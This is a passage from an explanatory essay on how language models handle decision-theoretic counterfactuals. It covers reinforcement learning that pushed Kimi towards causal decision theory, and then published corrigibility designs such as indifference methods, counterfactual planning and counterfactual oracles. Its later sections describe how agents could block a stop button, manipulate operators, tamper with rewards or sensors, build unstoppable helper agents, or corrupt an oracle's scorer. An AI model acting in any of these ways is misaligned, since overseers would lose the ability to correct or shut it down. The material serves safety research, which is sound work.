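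The researchers used 32 prompts. In one, two stallholders at a fair each post a price card, and the prompt says the other stallholder is another instance of the model, with the same weights and instructions. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the payoff depends on whether the haiku mentions a river. The prompts avoided words like "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway. Four of the prompts stated that the model's choice had no direct effect on its copy's.

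Training lasted 70 steps. At each step, the researchers had the model write 16 answers to every prompt and scored each by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then adjusted the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

### Why the scoring favours defection

Half of the prompts used the payoffs from the copy dilemma in the first section. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, while a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors:

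Cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15
Defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15

With these payoffs, a defector scores 17/15 more than a cooperator in any mixture of the two. If all 16 answers make the same choice, they score the same and the model doesn't change. Training can therefore only push the model towards defection, even though every answer scores 1 when all cooperate and 0 when all defect.

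The researchers defended the training against readers who thought it must be broken because it lowered the average score. They replied that the trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent, which is what this kind of algorithm improves. Subtracting the group's average didn't cause the drop, because training without that step would still favour defection on average, but with more noise.

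The scoring rule evaluates each answer while holding the other 15 fixed, so it already contains CDT's counterfactual. The researchers had built this comparison into the reward, so Kimi did not discover from experience that it was the right way to compare its options. In a related result, Bell and colleagues proved that learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies if they keep exploring. Kimi's algorithm adjusts the policy directly, but it too gives credit to single actions.

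Two changes to the scoring would favour cooperation, for different reasons. One is to score each copy on the pair's combined points, which are 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating then adds a point whatever the other copy does, so a CDT agent would cooperate too. This changes the agent's goal but not its counterfactuals. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the other change, which is to fix the randomness so that both copies always choose alike, as with the learners that shared a random number generator. This keeps the goal the same, but the reward no longer holds the other copy's choice fixed.

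A model can defect in this game without following CDT. Two copies of Kimi have the same probability of cooperating, but each makes its own random draw. If a model knew this probability exactly, perhaps from tests on its own weights, it would learn nothing more about its copy's choice from its own, and evidential decision theory (EDT) would recommend defecting. If it thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, choosing to cooperate would raise the chance that its copy cooperates to 2/3, still below the 3/4 that EDT requires with these payoffs. EDT clearly recommends cooperating if the model is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which.

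In the other half of the prompts, a defector who met a cooperator got 10 points instead of 2. Two copies that each cooperate with probability p average 9p − 8p² points each. That is 1 point if they always cooperate, but about 2.5 if they cooperate nine times in sixteen. An agent that chose the best policy for all its copies would therefore defect quite often on these prompts.

The researchers consider a similar case when discussing how a developer might prevent the effect. With a temptation of 2 points, the developer would only need to teach the model to pick the policy that would be best if every copy followed it. The model would then always cooperate, leaving no defections for training to reinforce. With a temptation of 4, the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time, so the model would sometimes defect, and training would make defection more common. The researchers suggest giving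 the model an outside source of random numbers so that it could keep cooperating 75% of the time.

### What changed outside the game

Because defection is ambiguous, the better evidence that Kimi moved towards CDT comes from questions outside its training. The researchers used 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes and classified each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 had moved the other way. They counted one answer per question, so some of the changes are probably due to chance, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

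Only three of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is the better choice only if others cooperate too), and three were abstract. The effect therefore extended well beyond the game used in training.

Kimi's written reasoning about the stallholders changed too. In an early sample, it deliberated at length before deciding that its copy would choose whatever it chose, so it should hold its price. In a sample from the last step, it compared its options for each possible choice by the copy, noted that it couldn't influence a simultaneous choice, and cut its price. Kimi gives the same payoffs and acknowledges that the other stallholder is a copy in both samples, but it holds fixed the match between their choices in the first and the copy's choice in the second.

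The researchers chose a very simple setting and designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on games that directly mirror this dilemma. More ordinary multi-agent training might push models towards CDT in a similar way, and there could be much more of it, but the push might also be weaker and noisier, and later training might easily reverse it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

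In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen predicts that reward-seeking models will probably behave according to CDT. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that a model aware of its situation could follow functional decision theory (FDT) throughout. It would defect in training, where its actions carry no evidence about its surroundings, and cooperate after release, when they do. Kimi's answers to abstract questions suggest that its training had a broader effect than this objection implies, but the researchers did not observe how Kimi treats its copies in real work.

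### Attitudes, abilities and DTBench

A model's stated view about which decision theory is correct and its choice to cut a price in a game don't have to match the counterfactuals it uses when it plans. A model might endorse FDT because it has read arguments for it, but treat its copies' behaviour as fixed while working on a task because it never thought about them.

The 130 attitude questions come from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. The benchmark also has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results, scores only the capability questions because the attitude questions have no correct answers. It gives 40% as the score for random guessing.

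Oesterheld and his co-authors introduced the benchmark in 2024 and found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic observed the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the benchmark's capability questions correctly. Misunderstanding the theories can't explain much about the attitudes of a model at that level.

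After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and any loss was hard to distinguish from noise. So the training changed which theory Kimi favoured but hardly affected its knowledge of what the theories imply.

Newer models lean further towards EDT, which may seem odd if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers takes this as evidence that AI companies have not yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. Most reinforcement learning involves no copies or predictors, and in those settings all the theories lead to the same choices.

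The attitude score is a rough measure. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will make another agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. The benchmark counts "no" as the CDT answer, and Opus 4.7 gave it four times out of four. But an assistant could think EDT is correct and still see no duty to warn anyone. The benchmark also has no separate category for FDT, even though Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite theory in all 100 answers.

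A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), used 64 problems with systematically varied stories and payoffs and collected 5,760 responses from 15 models. On average, 84% of the responses about attitudes supported EDT. The models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT. A tendency to give the evidential answer to everything may partly explain both results, since it would lead a model to favour EDT and to do well on questions about EDT but badly on questions about CDT.

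### Changing the prize in Newcomb's problem

In an informal survey in early 2026, all seven models tested chose one box in Newcomb's problem. They were ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. The models were then asked whether they would change their answers if the closed box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while Qwen declined to give a personal answer. The other four still took one box, although Gemini became much less confident.

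This variant is a better test than the original because EDT no longer automatically favours one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

EDT therefore takes both boxes, as CDT always does. FDT also does if the prediction depends on the agent's policy with the same accuracy. EDT takes one box only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

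A model that assumed 99% accuracy and still took one box was following neither EDT nor CDT. Grok is the clearest case, because it calculated both figures correctly and then chose the option with the lower one. DeepSeek did the same calculation and switched. Claude's answer is harder to classify because it compared $1,001 with $1,000, which is the right comparison for a perfect predictor, and an EDT agent facing a perfect predictor would also take one box.

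Claude also wrote that the size of the original prize had been part of the appeal of taking one box, and that it would be a mistake to switch when the stakes were low. But an EDT agent should switch when the other choice has the higher expected payoff, so applying EDT consistently can require different answers to the two versions of this problem.

The survey also included the smoking lesion, the case from earlier in which harmless smoking and cancer have a common genetic cause. Every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. A simple EDT agent would abstain, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, but it doesn't explain Grok's answer about the $1,001. The survey shows little about any particular model, because it used only a few prompts and small changes in wording affected the models' stated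 confidence.

### Games with signals of similarity

Games allow a more systematic test, because researchers can vary how closely the other player's choice should match the model's. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas when nothing is done to encourage cooperation. This is compatible with their preference for EDT, because an EDT agent also defects against a stranger if it has no reason to think that their choices are correlated.

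Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models to test whether models favour their own copies (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, ICML 2026). The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy matched theirs as with a copy whose policy did. Their apparent self-recognition therefore depended on inferred correlation, and loyalty to copies is an unlikely explanation for their cooperation. The result doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT, because a stranger may match a model's choices by reasoning in the same way.

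Cuhel and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. The models may have learned different ideas of what rational agents do against players who resemble them. Decision theorists also disagree about this.

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues published a study that replaced the simple distinction between correlated and uncorrelated players with a similarity score from 0% to 100%. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples for each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, with most of the change between about 60% and 80%. Kimi K2.6, before any training on copies, was among those that switched sharply.

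The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100%.

The score at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on what it assumes the other player will do if the two choices are not linked. According to Kundu and colleagues, most models assumed that the other player would defect in that case. With the payoffs of the copy dilemma, cooperating is then worth 2b − 1 and defecting is worth 0, where b is the similarity score, so an evidential agent should cooperate above 50%. A few models assumed instead that the other player would make the opposite choice to theirs. That makes b the probability of a match and raises the threshold to 75%. Two models could therefore both reason evidentially from the same score of 60% and still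 choose differently, because they make different assumptions about what the other player does in the remaining 40% of cases.

The models' written reasoning almost always gave weight to their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total welfare of both players. As the score rose, more of the reasoning treated the two choices as linked. When the researchers changed the payoffs, the models' choices changed fairly predictably, and the choices of models that reasoned for longer fitted the researchers' formula better. This is the best evidence in these studies that models choose by evidential comparison, since a model that had merely learned to approve of cooperation would have no reason to respond to the exact payoffs.

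Some of the responses were mistakes by any standard. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how another player will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 usually identified the score as noise, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Unlike the dispute between CDT and EDT, this error is about evidence, and data on how the other player chooses could correct it.

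The models were also generous when they judged similarity. In one test, the researchers calculated similarity from how often two models agreed on a very difficult exam. The scores were low, and the models defected almost every time. When the models instead estimated similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and cooperated more. Their average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2.

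### How much is imitation?

Language models learn from human writing, so their attitudes may simply repeat what people have written. If so, the most likely source is LessWrong, an online forum whose users strongly favour taking one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes, which was the most common answer. A model that imitated academic philosophers would not take one box as reliably as these models do. In informal tests in 2025, some models also called the predictor "Omega", the forum's usual name for it.

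A model may also give the answer it expects the user to want. One commenter on the Kimi experiment pointed out that FDT is a niche topic and that people who bring it up usually like it. Kimi made a similar point in its early reasoning about the stallholders, where one of its reasons for cooperating was that such puzzles are often meant to make language models cooperate with their copies.

Kimi's answers also varied with context more than a settled view would. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, the original model never answered yes in 20 attempts, while the trained model answered yes 18 times. When asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model never answered yes. Its reasoning shows that the mention of the forum led it to agree with the forum's users that cooperation is rational.

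Kimi was also told that LessWrong users preferred one-boxing by about nine to one and asked whether it favoured EDT or CDT. It chose CDT about 12% of the time before training and 25% afterwards. Even before training, just over half of its answers favouring CDT used hostile language about the forum. Kimi seems to have picked up a set of opinions that tend to go together in human writing, and training made that set more likely to appear.

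This suggests how the training could have changed Kimi's stated attitudes without including any arguments for CDT. In the text Kimi had learned from, people who defend defection in prisoner's dilemmas often appeal to CDT. Kimi may have learned to imitate these people from that text, and the reward that made it defect may also have made it imitate them more often.

Imitation explains models' responses to similarity scores less convincingly. People have written little about what to do against a player who is 70% similar, and the models' choices depended on both the payoffs and the wording. The models may have learned a method of calculation from human text and applied it to new cases, as a student does. But the responses to dice rolls show that a model can apply such a method without checking whether it is appropriate.

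In all of these experiments, researchers told the model about the copy, the predictor or the similarity score. An agent doing real work would first have to notice that something around it was likely to make the same choice. One prompt used to train Kimi describes two programs that share an hourly limit on requests to a server. If both send requests at full speed, both jobs fail. An agent in that position could use up the limit without holding any view about copies, because its world model didn't include the other program. To find out which counterfactuals the agent was using, researchers would first have to establish that it knew the other program was there and ran the same model.

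## Objectives that specify a counterfactual

Designers can write a counterfactual into an agent's goal instead of trying to find out which ones it uses. They have tried this most often with stop buttons. An agent that gets reward for running loses reward when somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. Indifference methods try to remove this reason by giving the agent, when it shuts down, the reward it would have received if it had kept running. To do this, designers have to specify what would have happened without the shutdown.

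### Paying an agent for being shut down

Suppose a machine develops a fault with probability 0.2, and a supervisor presses stop exactly when it does. To the agent controlling the machine, running is worth 10 without the fault and 2 with it. Before it knows whether there will be a fault, the agent can leave the button alone, block it and always run, or force a press and always stop. If it stops, it gets only the payment. The designers could set the payment in at least three ways:

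- The conditional payment is the average value of running, given that nobody presses stop. That happens only when there is no fault, so the payment is 10.
- The interventional payment is the average value of running under do(not pressed). The intervention doesn't change the chance of a fault, so the payment is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.
- The case-by-case payment is what running would have been worth in this very case, which is 10 without the fault and 2 with it.

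The agent's expected reward depends on the payment as follows:

| Payment | Leave the button alone | Block it | Force a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 10 | 8.4 | 10 |
| Interventional | 9.68 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Case-by-case | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

For example, under the interventional payment, an agent that leaves the button alone receives 10 in the 80% of cases where it runs and 8.4 in the other 20%, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.4 = 9.68.

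Only the case-by-case payment makes the agent fully indifferent. The other two also give it no reason to block the button, but they give it too much for stopping when there is a fault. Under the conditional payment, a fault doesn't lower the agent's payoff, so it has no reason to maintain the machine. Under the interventional payment, if the agent learned that running would be worth only 5 today, for some reason the supervisor doesn't care about, it would gain 3.4 by forcing a press. Under the case-by-case payment, a fault always lowers the agent's payoff by 8, and it never gains by forcing a press.

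The three payments use quantities from levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Experiments alone can't generally settle level 3 answers, but an engineer can easily settle this one by inspecting the machine for the fault. If luck also affected the value of running, the designers could pay the average over the luck, as long as neither the agent's choice nor the supervisor's depended on it.

### Published indifference methods

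Utility indifference, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, resembles the conditional payment. Carey and Everitt (2023) write out the algorithm in *Human Control* and explain that the agent maximises its expected reward given that nobody asks it to stop. In the example, this expected reward is 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and 8.4 if it blocks the button. It is undefined if the agent forces a press, because the agent would be conditioning on an event with probability zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. The table avoids this problem by fixing the payment in advance, and Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference avoids it by assuming that both instructions always have some chance of occurring.

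Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, uses the same intervention as the interventional payment but applies it to the agent's whole score:

E[R_N | do(not pressed)] + E[R_S | do(pressed)]

R_N is the reward for the normal task and R_S is the reward for shutting down properly. The agent can't raise this score by making a press more or less likely, because the formula always counts both cases. In the fault example, the first term is 8.4 for all three actions, so causal indifference doesn't make the agent prefer to leave the button alone, as the 8.4 payment does. The second term gives the agent a reason to keep the button connected, because if the button were disconnected, the agent would keep running after a press.

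The case-by-case payment has a counterpart in the corrective rewards that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use to switch an agent from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives:

C = (the most R it could expect from here) − (the R′ it expects from here)

The calculation starts from the agent's actual history. If that history reveals the fault, the payment takes the fault into account. Otherwise, the payment is an average over whatever remains hidden.

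Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot can judge this correctly from their looks two-thirds of the time. It loses a point if it asks to see identification, or if a human spot check, which covers 1% of customers, finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses one for serving somebody without. The robot therefore gives wristbands to everyone, which earns it an average of 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

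A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels what the robot expects to earn at the bar, so it goes back to judging customers by their looks. Another remedy rewards drinks according to whether the customer *would have had* a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot can't influence that hypothetical result, so it serves the people it believes are adults. But the real wristband no longer determines whom the robot should serve. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't work when people want to control the agent through the real event, as they do with a stop button.

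They also note that an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the corrective reward from its own program, so it has no reason to keep the mechanism that makes it indifferent. They suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent would lose a little by deleting the reward.

### Conditions for human control

Removing an agent's reason to interfere with a button doesn't ensure that the button is useful. A chatbot whose goal is to prolong conversations might shut down whenever a user asks, but steer the conversation so that the user never asks. Carey and Everitt therefore define three conditions for control. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 mean that the system and any other agents it has built have shut down. U is the human's utility, where 0 is neutral.

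- Obedience means that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so the system would certainly shut down if somebody asked.
- Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect letting the system continue to be worse than stopping it.
- Caution means that the expected value of U would be at least 0 if the system shut down. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

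An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the expected value of U is then at least 0. Whenever stopping would be better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping would give an expected U of at least 0.

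Without the do(), the definition of obedience would require only that the system never ignore a request that somebody actually makes. A chatbot that talked every user out of asking would meet this weaker requirement, even if it would have ignored any request.

Carey and Everitt also consider changes in what the human wants. An agent is non-obstructive for a given change if the human would still do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that doesn't make the human less vigilant. An agent that knows what people want may fail this test. In one example, a chatbot correctly works out when its user would be better off without it, but it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same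 behaviour would give a utility of −1, while shutting down would give 0.

Indifference methods don't meet these conditions in general. A utility-indifferent agent plans as though nobody will press the button, so it may build other agents that can't be stopped, or neglect equipment that matters only during shutdown. Causal indifference fixes both problems because the agent has to prepare for a press. But neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which manipulating the operator brings the agent more reward while it runs. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator, then obey whatever instruction they receive, so some operators who would have wanted a shutdown don't ask for one. Average human utility is −1/4.

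Carey and Everitt instead propose using the three conditions as constraints on what the agent may do. They concede that vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. A designer who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a stop button.

### Planning in a world that the designer has edited

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change the world in which the agent plans. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents that work in three steps:

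1. A learning system observes the real world and learns to predict how each state follows from the previous state and the agent's action.
2. The agent builds a planning world from these predictions, with changes that the designer has specified.
3. The agent finds the best policy for the planning world and takes that policy's next action in the real world.

Holtman uses the same mathematics as Pearl, but says that he uses causal models as "agent specifications, not theories about the world". The designer's changes can't be wrong in the way the learned predictions can, because they don't describe anything. In one of Holtman's simplest designs, the planning world ends after a fixed number of steps, so the agent never pursues plans whose benefits would come later, even though it will still be running then.

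For a stop button, a press makes the agent do nothing from then on in the real world, but the designer removes that effect from the planning world, where the agent carries on as if nobody had pressed. In the fault example, this change makes all three actions worth 8.4, as the case-by-case payment does, but nobody has to calculate a payment.

Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the real agent, which carries out the planned actions. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the button can't stop that agent. Holtman argues that expecting a clever enough agent to realise that the button can keep it from its reward confuses the two.

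His second main design lets people correct the reward function through an input terminal. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips can either make 10 of them or use the terminal to install a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. If it scores each future step with the function the terminal will hold at that step, it will install the new one. It would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's planning world instead scores every future step with the function the terminal holds now. The agent then gains nothing by installing a different function, so it makes paperclips. But the real agent builds a new planning world at each step, so a correction takes effect as soon as somebody enters it.

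Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) discuss this kind of scoring as current-RF (reward function) optimisation in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, such as by feeding false readings to a sensor. They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, causal graphs that mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to a reward, so a designer can look for paths to remove. A diagram can rule out such a goal if the designer has not missed any arrows, but it cannot show that the goal is present, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

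Scoring with the current reward function doesn't protect the function's inputs. If the function counts paperclips through a sensor, the agent can still gain by corrupting the sensor. Holtman suggests capping the reward, so that tampering can yield at most B in total, and placing alarms around the sensor. Suppose a plan to tamper has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, and the penalty for doing so is 200B. The expected penalty is then 2B, twice the most that tampering could yield.

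Holtman also lists problems that remain after he removes the button's effect. The agent might plan to make paperclips faster by threatening people. The people in its planning world still believe the button works, so the threats will be more effective if it first blocks their way to the button. The real agent may then do the same. It might also dismantle the input terminal for scrap metal, because it is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to the metal. Or it might build a second agent to help it, probably without a stop button, because adding one wouldn't produce more paperclips. Holtman describes stopping such agents as an unsolved problem.

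### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but it can still affect the world if people act on its answers. Rewarding it for accuracy may encourage it to make predictions that come true because people read them. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a 95% chance if people read a prediction that it will fail, because customers then withdraw their money. An oracle scored on the predictions people read will be right 90% of the time if it predicts survival and 95% of the time if it predicts failure, so it will predict failure.

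Armstrong's counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. On randomly chosen occasions, a machine erases the answer before anyone sees it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. In the bank example, predicting survival is right 90% of the time on these occasions. People read the answers on the other occasions, when the oracle has nothing to gain from influencing them.

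Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that only predicts the next observation can make its prediction conditional on an erasure. For this to work, the prediction p must have no effect on the outcome o once the erasure e has happened. For any two predictions p and p′ and any history h:

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′)

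Armstrong points out that such a prediction is easier to understand than an ordinary one. It describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, whereas an ordinary prediction has to remain accurate after people read it. Comparing the two also gives a measure of how manipulative a prediction might be. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 10% if nobody sees a prediction and 95% if people read that the bank will fail.

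Holtman's version puts the erasure in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen, although in reality they always see the answer. The oracle must therefore predict how people would respond to a blank screen they have never seen. It could learn from past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. Random erasures in the real world would also provide the missing data, but people would then sometimes get no answer.

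The choice of counterfactual affects what the answer is good for. A prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it can serve as a warning that people can act on, but not as a forecast of what will happen after everyone has read it. Holtman notes a complication that Armstrong and O'Rourke had raised. If people who see a blank screen instead of an answer routinely ask a second oracle, the first oracle has to predict a world in which they act on the second one's advice.

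Critics have also objected that the design only moves the security problem to the machine that scores the erased answers. A very capable oracle might find an answer that corrupts this machine, and people couldn't check for this because no one is allowed to read the erased answers. While the oracle is still learning, it may also try answers at random, including harmful ones that people will read.

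Another objection is that the oracle's behavior may depend on what it holds fixed when it evaluates its choices. The design assumes that the oracle cares only about its score on the present question. Suppose many copies of it answer questions at once, and the world would be easier to predict if people read a certain message. An oracle that uses causal decision theory gains nothing by including the message, because it earns reward only if nobody reads its own answer. An oracle that uses functional decision theory might include it, since all the copies would then do the same, and those with erased answers would benefit from the ones people read. Two oracles with the same reward rule could therefore behave differently. Scientist AI, a later proposal, aims for a predictor with no goals of its own.

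### A baseline of doing nothing

A more recent design, published in February 2026, replaces indifference with a ranked list of goals. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five goals, weighted so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a failure on a higher one:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
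4. avoid large or irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The agent earns a point for waiting and loses one for acting without approval or switching itself off. It therefore prefers human control to either alternative, while an indifferent agent has no preference.

The second and fourth goals use the counterfactual. The agent compares the state it expects after its action with the state it would expect if it did nothing at this step and everything else carried on. If people already can't reach the switch, the agent isn't penalized for leaving it out of reach.

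This baseline is a design choice. It restarts from the present at every step, so it includes the effects of anything the agent has already done. Suppose the agent sets a timer that will cut the switch's power tomorrow. Tomorrow the power will fail even if the agent does nothing then, so the comparison at that step will show no harm. The agent is penalized only if the comparison made when it set the timer extended far enough ahead to include the power failure. A baseline in which the agent had never acted would count the harm whenever it occurred, but the agent would have to work out how the world would have developed without its actions.

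Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the ranking makes the agent wait, preserve the switch and tell the truth, and he extends the guarantee to longer games. He also shows that following instructions and benefiting people are logically independent, so he adopts Carey and Everitt's assumptions about vigilance and caution to show that people benefit.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the agent has learned the goals imperfectly. In the one-round game, the chance of any safety failure is at most:

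C × (planning error + 4 × goal error)

C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, which the designer sets through the weights. If each margin is 1 and both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3 × 0.05, or 15%. But the goal error is the largest error over every possible history, so testing the agent on typical cases wouldn't show how large it is.

The formula also doesn't cover every mistake about the world. Nayebi's second goal compares two predictions the agent makes from its own beliefs. If the agent wrongly believes that a cable has nothing to do with the off switch, it will expect the switch to work whether or not it cuts the cable, so the goal won't penalize cutting it.

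### When the agent's causal model is not the designer's

Every design in this section depends on predictions, and the agent's predictions may differ from the designers'. In the fault example, suppose the designers use the case-by-case payment and correctly set it at 2 when there is a fault, but the agent believes that running with a fault is worth 6. The agent expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 from leaving the button alone and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 from blocking it, so it blocks the button.

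Armstrong and O'Rourke advise designers to define these methods in the agent's own model when it differs from the true one. The payment for a fault would then be 6. The agent would expect 9.2 from all three actions and have no reason to interfere, though it would still be wrong about the fault. Indifference therefore requires the payment to match the agent's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

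To follow this advice, the designers need access to the agent's beliefs. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) doubts they will usually have it. Few leading systems used explicit causal models when he wrote, and a system that has learned causal facts may store them across millions of weights that nobody can easily read or edit. Richens and Everitt's theorem offers limited help, because few systems are as adaptable as it requires, and even for those it guarantees only level 2 knowledge.

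Carey gives the example of a recommender system that learns to change its users' tastes. To make it ignore this way of earning reward, its designers need either the system's own model of how it changes people or data on how tastes would develop without it. Such data may be expensive to collect.

Even if the designers can read the model, it may not contain the variable they have in mind. "Not pressed" could mean that the supervisor never wants to press the button, that something prevents the supervisor from pressing it, or that the signal never arrives. If the planning world blocks only the signal, the agent will expect supervisors to press the button, find that it doesn't work, and try something else. Holtman reports that in simulations of an agent with an input terminal, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal had no effect. An agent that expects such attacks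 may prepare for them in the real world, where the terminal works.

A hidden common cause can also defeat the method. Armstrong proposes a formula for an agent that should ignore its influence on some variable b, such as whether anyone presses a button. The agent chooses the action a that maximises:

Σ P(b | default action) × E[score | b, a]

This works if nothing hidden affects both b and the score, but in the fault example, the fault affects both. Let the score be the value of running the machine, and let the default be to leave the button alone, so that the chance of a press is 0.2. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. Suppose the agent can force a press almost every time, and the supervisor decides as usual on the rare occasions when this fails. Most of the machines with a forced press have no fault, so their average value is about 8.4. When nobody presses, there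 is no fault and the value is 10. The formula gives forcing a press a score of about 0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.68. Forcing a press raises the agent's score without improving anything, because it makes a press weaker evidence of a fault.

The learned model may even misrepresent what an action is. An agent's records contain only actions that its own hardware computed. Holtman describes a model that predicts these records perfectly by simulating the hardware and ignoring the action the planner proposes. In a planning world built on that model, every proposed action would have the same result, so the plan would be worthless. According to Holtman, random exploration and a preference for simpler models usually prevent this, because random actions break the link between an action and whatever normally determines it.

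A wrong model of people can be more harmful than a wrong model of machinery. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to satisfy the preferences it infers from a human's behaviour. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an operator wants one of three things and the agent believes that manipulating the operator will shift the operator's answer by one place. The agent manipulates the operator, corrects for the shift and expects a utility above 2/3. If the operator answers accurately despite the manipulation, the agent delivers the wrong thing and expected utility is −2/3. An agent that did what the operator asked, without manipulation, would get 2/3 whether or not manipulation would have shifted the answer.

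Designers could try to build the counterfactual into training, so that they wouldn't have to read or edit a model. One proposal would train an agent only in simulated worlds where something outside its control fixes whether people want to stop it. Its behaviour would never affect their wishes in those worlds, so training would give it no reason to manipulate them. The main objection is that a capable agent might notice, once released, that its behaviour now does affect people's wishes. Its training would not have covered that situation, so the designers would have no grounds for assuming that it would still treat those wishes as fixed.

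## What an overseer can infer and whose counterfactuals count

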